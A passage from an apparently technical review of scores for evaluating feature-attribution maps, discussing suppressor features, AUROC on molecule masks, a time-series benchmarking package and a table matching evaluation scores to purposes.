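But the experiment does not rule out suppressors, which by definition predict nothing on their own. Subtracting the influence of other brain regions even makes them useful to the model, because it has to estimate the same correction from the scan. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement but argue that medical explanations should concentrate on regions directly related to the target. The high false-positive rates therefore count against LRP under a data-based definition of importance, but some of the highlighted regions might be correct under a model-based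 one.

### Uses of AUROC in 2026

AUROC is still in use. Matuszek and colleagues report AUROC and average precision for their hand-built networks, computing each score per molecule and then averaging it over molecules. They prove that when AUROC is 1, some threshold selects exactly the atoms the network needs, in the sense that keeping only these atoms preserves the network's output and removing them abolishes it. They add that this does not make the explanation perfect, because a user without a mask may not be able to find the threshold.

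For molecules without the group of atoms that a network detects, the mask is empty and none of the scores above is informative. For these molecules, Matuszek and colleagues check whether any atom's score is an outlier, meaning more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the lower quartile or above the upper one. Nearly all maps had no outliers. The check detects misleading highlights, but a map full of zeros also has no outliers, so the check is useful only alongside a score for molecules that contain the group.

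The Python package in *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) generates time series with masks and offers eight scores, including AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve, mass accuracy and top-k precision, but not PREC90. It also offers the pointing game, which only checks whether the highest-scoring time point is important. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also use a variant of AUROC.

Some studies also use mass accuracy and top-k precision with masks that do not mark features known to be important. *SAIL* (2026) uses both on scans of the eye, with a mask that covers the retinal tissue. A high score there shows that the importance lies in the retina rather than the empty background, but not that the map highlights the signs of disease.

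### Choosing a score

The field has no agreed standard for evaluating explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2026) reviewed 362 publications on the subject and sorted their measures into 41 groups. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau et al., 2024) used eight datasets to compare measures that need no mask. It found that different measures capture different properties and that results on one dataset often do not carry over to another. It recommends testing attribution methods again for each application.

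Experimenters should choose scores before seeing the results, based on which errors matter to the people who will use the maps. One score is rarely enough. AUROC and average precision together assess the whole ranking and its top, and mass accuracy also accounts for the sizes of the attributions.

| Purpose | Score | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Compare whole rankings when prevalence varies | AUROC | Easy background features raise it |
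| Find out whether a method ever ranks an unimportant feature too high | Share of maps with an AUROC of 1 | Ignores the gap between scores |
| Penalise false positives at the top more than misses | Average precision | Depends on prevalence and on how the software handles ties |
| Judge the top of the ranking when prevalence varies | Partial AUROC | The range of specificities must suit the image size |
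| Report one easily understood number at a fixed cut-off | Sensitivity at fixed specificity | One more false positive can reduce it to zero |
| Check as many top features as there are important ones | Top-k precision with k = P | Counts a miss as heavily as a false positive |
| Allow for models that use only some important features | Mass accuracy | One correct pixel is enough for a perfect score |
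| Treat near misses as minor errors | Earth mover's distance | Uninformative maps can score highly |
| Compare new results with the 2022 benchmark | PREC90 | Needs P, N, k and the same threshold and tie rules |
| Score inputs without important features | Outlier check | Empty maps pass |
| Test a model when no mask exists | Deletion test | May disagree with scores based on a mask |
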